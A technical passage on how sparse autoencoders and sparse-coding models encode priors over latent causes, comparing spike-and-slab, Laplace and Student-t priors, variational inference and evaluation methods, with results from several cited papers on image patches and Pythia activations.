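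The paper considers this tradeoff acceptable because concepts appear mainly in the slow patterns. The labels favour that conclusion because they mark objects and surfaces, which a prior that prefers contiguous regions should be good at finding. A latent for a fine texture or edge would score poorly against these labels even if the vision model uses that feature.

The paper also reports results at other sparsity levels, so the two methods can be compared at equal reconstruction. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with 8 active latents and Spatial-SAE with 64, eight times as many, both explain 61.1% of the variance. Their normalised F1 scores are 58.0 and 61.0, a gap of only 3 points, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 over five training runs. But making the ordinary autoencoder sparser barely improved its F1, so worse reconstruction can't by itself account for Spatial-SAE's gain.

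### When the data outweigh the prior

Codes inferred under an independent prior can still be dependent, because the posterior also includes the likelihood. Whenever the activations clearly show two causes together, the MAP code will include both.

Suppose a cause is present on 1% of inputs, and a second cause is present on 90% of those inputs. Their directions are perpendicular, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the second cause's magnitudes are exponential with mean 5. An independent prior with a rate of 1% and a slab of width 20 gives the second latent a threshold of 3.90, regardless of the first latent. A prior that included the dependence would lower the threshold to 1.26 whenever the first cause was clearly present. The second latent would then detect 78% of the joint appearances instead of 47%. The independent prior misses weak appearances of the second cause but detects strong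 ones just as well, and the two latents still fire together far more often than they would by chance.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general version of this point. It studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week, whose activations form curves or surfaces. Any autoencoder that reconstructs these activations well must preserve their geometry in its codes, whatever its assumptions. It remains open whether the codes organise that geometry in a way that a researcher can use.

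They distinguish several ways of representing such a surface. A small group of latents may span the whole surface and fire together everywhere on it. Or each latent may cover only part of the surface, so that a latent for Monday and one for Thursday rarely fire together. They mostly found a mixture, with many redundant latents that each respond to several regions.

Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to the on-off patterns of trained codes to find latents that belong together. The model includes the pairwise terms $J_{ij}$ that the standard losses leave out. On synthetic data with known surfaces, the fitted terms formed blocks that matched the true groups, even where no compact group of latents had captured the surface. So the codes had kept dependencies that the training prior didn't contain. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search the best current option for language models,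 but unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

Absorption limits what such a repair can do. The data can correct a prior only when one explanation fits better than another. In the example with animals and dogs, both dictionaries fit every input perfectly, so more activations would not change the choice. After merging, the "animal" latent and the "dog" latent never fire on the same input, so a pairwise model fitted to the codes would represent them as mutually exclusive, although both causes are present whenever a dog is.

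## Models that state their prior openly, and how priors can be compared

Bhalla and colleagues fitted their pairwise model to codes that a different prior had already shaped. A researcher can also write the prior down first and derive the training procedure from it. She chooses a form for $p(z)$, leaves quantities such as rates and slab widths open, and fits them together with the dictionary by maximising the likelihood

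$$p(x \mid D) = \int p(x \mid z, D)\, p(z)\, dz.$$

Unlike joint training with Olshausen's shortcut, variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution $Q(z)$ and maximises

$$\log p(x \mid D) - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x, D)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ is from the posterior. Because it is never negative, subtracting it from the log likelihood gives a lower bound on the log likelihood. One can evaluate this bound even when neither the log likelihood nor the divergence is tractable alone.

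This gives a distribution over codes instead of a single code, which helps estimate firing rates. In the running example, the L0 thresholds made the latent fire less often than its cause. The posterior probabilities average to the true rate of 1% if the model is right, because each weak appearance of the cause counts as a fraction of a firing.

### Spike-and-slab sparse coding

Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, built a model of this kind to find features for image recognition. Each latent has a switch $h_i$, which is 0 or 1, and a strength $a_i$:

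$$P(h_i = 1) = \pi_i, \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \tau_i^2) \text{ if } h_i = 1, \qquad x = \sum_i h_i a_i d_i + \varepsilon.$$

Training fits a separate rate, slab mean and slab width for each latent. The directions have length 1, and strengths can be positive or negative.

The exact posterior is intractable, so the team approximates it with a product of one factor $Q(h_i, a_i)$ per latent. This approximation keeps the dependence between each latent's switch and its strength but assumes that different latents are independent given $x$. Inference starts from the prior rates, and each round recomputes every latent's probability from the part of $x$ that the other latents leave unexplained.

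This allows explaining away. In the earlier example with two directions at cosine 0.6 and $x = 5d_1$, suppose both latents have a rate of 1% and a slab with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The second latent has a 13% probability of being active given only its projection of 3. This falls to 0.2% once the first latent's contribution to $x$ is taken into account.

To use parallel hardware, Goodfellow and colleagues update all latents at once and move each one only part of the way toward its new value. This removes the guarantee that every round improves the approximation, but it worked well enough to train over 8,000 latents on whole colour images. In one trained model, 99.7% of the switch probabilities were below 1%.

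They object to the Laplace prior partly because one parameter controls both sparsity and shrinkage, and because it gives zeros only under MAP estimation. They add that it isn't obvious how to get sparse features from a variational approximation to a Laplace posterior. Someone who wants both a posterior and zeros therefore has to change the prior.

The results don't show that this prior finds better causes. In the workshop paper *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery*, Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012) fed the switch probabilities to a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The classifier reached 78.3% accuracy (±0.9 points), compared with 78.8% (±0.9 points) for sparse coding. The spike-and-slab features did better with a moderate number of labels, and they won a transfer-learning competition with 48.6% accuracy. But a classifier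 can work well with directions that mix several causes.

### Posteriors with several peaks

With a Laplace prior, the negative log posterior is convex, so the posterior has a single peak. Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012) point out in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* that a spike-and-slab posterior can have many peaks, and that their number grows exponentially with the number of latents. Each possible support contributes its own Gaussian over the strengths, and several supports may explain $x$ well.

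Suppose two directions have cosine similarity 0.9, and $x$ has length 5 and lies exactly between them. The rates, slabs and noise are the same as in the previous example. The table compares the exact posterior with a factored approximation that has converged on the first latent.

| Active latents | Exact posterior | Factored approximation |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 49.6% | 99.2% |
| Second only | 49.6% | Less than 0.01% |
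| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The factored approximation puts almost all its probability on the first latent being the active one, although the data favor neither latent, and it could equally well have put it on the second. Under a Laplace prior with $\beta = 0.2$, the posterior instead has a single peak, where both latents are active, each with value 2.46.

Sheikh and colleagues therefore avoid the factored form. Their truncated method keeps only the most probable supports for each input and handles the strengths under each support exactly. It then sets each latent's rate to its average posterior probability of being active, and updates the slab, the noise and the dictionary similarly. Finding the most probable supports is the hard part, because even 20 latents have over a million possible supports.

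Sheikh and colleagues compared the truncated method with a factored method on separating mixed signals and removing noise from images, and the truncated method did better on both. In denoising, the factored method stopped improving as the number of latents grew. They also cite earlier evidence that factored inference biases the learned directions towards being perpendicular, because such directions fit its assumption of independence. So when a model with an explicit prior learns an odd dictionary, the cause can be the approximate inference rather than the prior.

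### Tests on held-out data

Mohamed, Heller and Ghahramani (2011), in *Bayesian and L1 Approaches for Sparse Unsupervised Learning*, ran a comparison that partly separates the prior from the estimator. They tested three methods:

- L1 optimisation, which gives the MAP code under a Laplace prior
- the Laplace prior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many codes from the posterior and averages over them
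- a spike-and-slab prior with MCMC

The first two methods use the same prior in different ways, while the last two both average over a posterior but have different priors. The team hid a random 10% of the entries in each data matrix, fitted the models to the rest, and scored their predictions of the hidden entries by squared error and log probability. They repeated this for 20 random choices of entries. They chose the L1 method's penalty strengths by cross-validation, whereas the Bayesian methods learned theirs.

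On 10,000 natural image patches of 144 pixels each, L1 and the two Bayesian methods performed about equally well when there were few latents. With more latents than pixels, up to 192, both Bayesian methods outperformed L1, and the spike-and-slab prior did much better than the Laplace prior. This suggests that averaging and the choice of prior each contributed to the gain.

Spike-and-slab also did best on synthetic block images and on data about animals, newsgroup texts and human genes. On the newsgroup data, L1 reconstructed too few of the 1,436 non-zero word counts. Sampling is usually much slower than optimisation, but spike-and-slab still predicted better when its sampler had only as much time as L1 needed, including the search for L1's penalty strengths.

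This is the best direct evidence here for preferring a spike-and-slab prior to a Laplace one, but it concerns prediction. Mohamed and colleagues didn't report whether the models recovered the four features behind the block images. Their most overcomplete image model also had only 1.3 latents per dimension, far fewer than a typical sparse autoencoder.

### When the bound prefers the wrong prior

A likelihood can also help choose between priors of one family. Berkes, Turner and Sahani, in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, asked how sparse a prior should be for natural images. They used a Student-t prior, whose density is proportional to

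$$\left(1 + \frac{z^2}{\alpha\lambda^2}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives heavier tails and sparser codes. The prior's negative log has the same form as Olshausen and Field's penalty $\log(1+z^2)$.

They estimated the likelihood with the variational lower bound and with annealed importance sampling, a slower method that moves samples gradually from the prior to the posterior and doesn't force the posterior into a simple shape.

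On artificial data from three sources with $\alpha = 2.5$, the likelihood estimates from annealed importance sampling were highest for values of $\alpha$ close to the true one, while the variational bound was highest for less sparse priors. The bound approximates the posterior with a single-peaked distribution, which fits well when the prior is nearly Gaussian and badly when the prior is very sparse and the posterior has many peaks. The bad fit makes the KL term larger, which lowers the bound for the sparser prior even if its likelihood is higher.

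The same conflict appeared on natural images, in 9 × 9 pixel patches reduced to 36 dimensions, where the bound and the sampled likelihood ranked the priors in nearly opposite orders. The bound rose with $\alpha$ until about 5, then levelled off and declined. The sampled likelihood rose steadily as the prior became sparser, peaking at $\alpha = 2.09$, the sparse end of the range.

In the earlier notation for the penalty $\log(1+z^2)$, $\alpha = 2.09$ corresponds to $\beta = 1.55$, just outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 in which that prior generates compressible vectors. A heavier tail might have fitted better, though Berkes and colleagues doubt that real data contain values as extreme as such priors allow. The models kept only 1 to 1.3 latents per dimension, and Berkes and colleagues suggest that much larger dictionaries with this prior may overfit.

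*Hamiltonian Annealed Importance Sampling for partition function estimation* (2012) tested a Laplace prior, which Berkes and colleagues did not, also on image patches reduced to 36 dimensions. A Student-t model beat the Laplace models by more than 7 nats, but it was a product of experts, which applies the heavy-tailed function to the outputs of filters rather than to hidden causes.

A better density model doesn't guarantee better reconstructions. *Large Scale Variational Inference and Experimental Design for Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (2008) found in a test on a medical image that Student-t priors reconstructed worse than a Laplace prior of equal variance at every setting, and that the sparsest Student-t priors smoothed away fine detail. The optimisation problem isn't convex with a Student-t prior, so poor optimisation may have contributed to the worse results.

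### Noise before TopK

Variational autoencoders applied to neural network activations use an explicit prior over the latents. The encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent, and the decoder receives a random value drawn from the distribution they define. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior.

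Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, gave every latent a standard normal prior and trained on activations from Pythia-70M. This prior isn't sparse, and the KL term alone didn't produce sparse codes, so they applied TopK to the sampled values. With $\sigma_i$ fixed at 1, the KL term is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i \mu_i^2.$$

Splitting a value equally between two latents with the same direction halves this penalty. The prior therefore favours spreading a cause over several latents, and all the sparsity comes from TopK.

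In an early version of the paper, the variational autoencoder did worse than an ordinary TopK autoencoder on most measures and had many more dead latents, which Baker and Li blamed on the KL term. That comparison didn't test variational inference, because their revised analysis found that with fixed $\sigma_i$ the released configuration did no sampling and was therefore a TopK autoencoder with a squared penalty on its latents. A separate implementation of that penalty gave the same results once details such as the initial scale of the dictionary matched.

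Turning on sampling reduced the variance the autoencoder explained from 90% to 33%. Removing the KL term recovered only 2 percentage points, so the sampling noise accounted for about 96% of the drop.

The noise did this damage because the autoencoder added it before TopK selected the latents. Even the smallest noise the design allowed was at least 80 times the typical gap between the last latent selected and the first one rejected. In one trained model with 256 active latents, 71% of those selected weren't among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of zero. Two passes on the same token selected sets that overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance.

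JumpReLU's learned threshold didn't solve the problem. With strong noise, the average L0 fell to 122 against a target of 256. Even with weaker noise and L0 close to the target, the model explained at most 79% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise.

The failure is evidence against this way of approximating the posterior, but it is little evidence against sparse priors, since the model didn't have one. Baker and Li suggest putting the noise into the choice of active latents, and mention a spike-and-slab prior as an option they haven't tried. The tools for this exist in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), where the encoder outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a probability of being active for each latent, and the prior gives all latents the same fixed rate. But that model recovers signals from indirect measurements,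 so its results don't show how well the approach would work on activations.

### VAEase

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* proposes VAEase, which also has a standard normal prior but manages without TopK. For one latent, the KL term is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_i^2\right).$$

This term is zero if the encoder leaves the latent at the prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To carry information about $x$, the latent needs a smaller $\sigma_i$. The term is $\mu_i^2/2$ plus 1.8 at $\sigma_i = 0.1$, and $\mu_i^2/2$ plus 4.1 at $\sigma_i = 0.01$. The loss therefore contains something like an inclusion penalty, although the prior has no spike. This penalty comes from specifying a value precisely, much like the part of $\eta$ that came from the width of the slab.

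In an ordinary variational autoencoder, unused latents contain random noise, which the decoder has to ignore by giving those latents zero weight. This switches them off for every input, so the same latents tend to be active on all inputs. VAEase multiplies each sampled value by $1-\sigma_i$ before decoding. This removes the noise from unused latents and hardly changes the others, so different inputs can use different latents.

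The main theorem concerns data that lie on several smooth surfaces whose dimensions add up to no more than the number of latents. As the decoder's noise variance goes to zero, the best solution reconstructs almost perfectly, and on nearly every input the number of active latents equals the dimension of the surface. An ordinary variational autoencoder can't always achieve this. The theorem doesn't show that the active latents match the causes, since any four independent directions in a four-dimensional subspace give the right count.

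A second result covers a single input and a known dictionary of $n$ perpendicular directions with learnable scales. In this setting, the VAEase loss has one minimum, whereas a sparse autoencoder's loss can have $2^n$ local minima. Having fewer minima might make training easier, but the setting is far simpler than learning a dictionary.

On synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, the L1 autoencoder used 10, 11 and 8, and TopK with $K=4$ used 10, 10 and 7. TopK used more than four latents per subspace because it activated different latents in different parts of a subspace. The next table gives results for about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia model.

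| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Log penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error with the fewest active latents. The two variational models have the same prior, so the large difference between them comes from the gate in the decoder. This supports the view that a variational model can fail on activations for reasons unrelated to its prior. VAEase's lead was smaller on handwritten digits, where it used 16.2 latents and TopK used 16.0. The experiment didn't test whether the latents are interpretable.

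Because of the gate, a lower VAEase loss isn't evidence for the model's prior. The decoder receives $\sigma_i$, which the encoder computes from $x$ itself, so the loss is no longer a bound on the likelihood of a model that could have generated $x$.

### Checking a prior against trained latents

A histogram of an ordinary autoencoder's latent values is a poor check on the prior, because the values have already passed through a threshold that depends on that prior. For a cause that is always present, with exponential magnitudes of mean 5, L1 gave some false zeros and L0 gives many more. At a threshold of 3.90, the latent would be zero on about 53% of inputs and above 3.90 on the rest, so the histogram would look like clear evidence of a spike and a slab even though the cause is never absent.

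The values above the threshold are more useful, because an L0 penalty doesn't shrink them. A uniform slab from 0 to 20 predicts that active values average about 12, but in the running example they average about 8.9, so with enough data the histogram would rule out that slab. If causes overlap, one would have to simulate the expected histogram by encoding activations generated from the prior.

Synthetic data with known causes can show whether a method recovers the right directions and supports. It can also test the method used to compare priors, which is how Berkes and colleagues found the bias in the variational bound. However, the experimenter chooses how the synthetic causes behave, so success shows only that the method would work on real data whose causes behave the same way.

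Held-out likelihood needs no labels and uses the real activations. It measures how well the prior, noise model and dictionary together predict new data, so a good prior can score badly if the noise model is poor. It can also be higher for the wrong dictionary. In the example with animals and dogs, assuming independent rates made the merged dictionary's on-off patterns more probable, and more held-out data would not correct this error.

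If autoencoders trained with L1, L0 and TopK all find the same direction, it probably doesn't depend on what they assume about magnitudes or the number of active causes. But all three use a linear model and favor merging "animal" with "dog", so they can make the same mistake. Disagreement is easier to interpret if the encoder, dictionary size and average L0 are the same. Even then, autoencoders with the same penalty differ between random seeds, so one should measure that variation first and attribute only the excess to the penalty.
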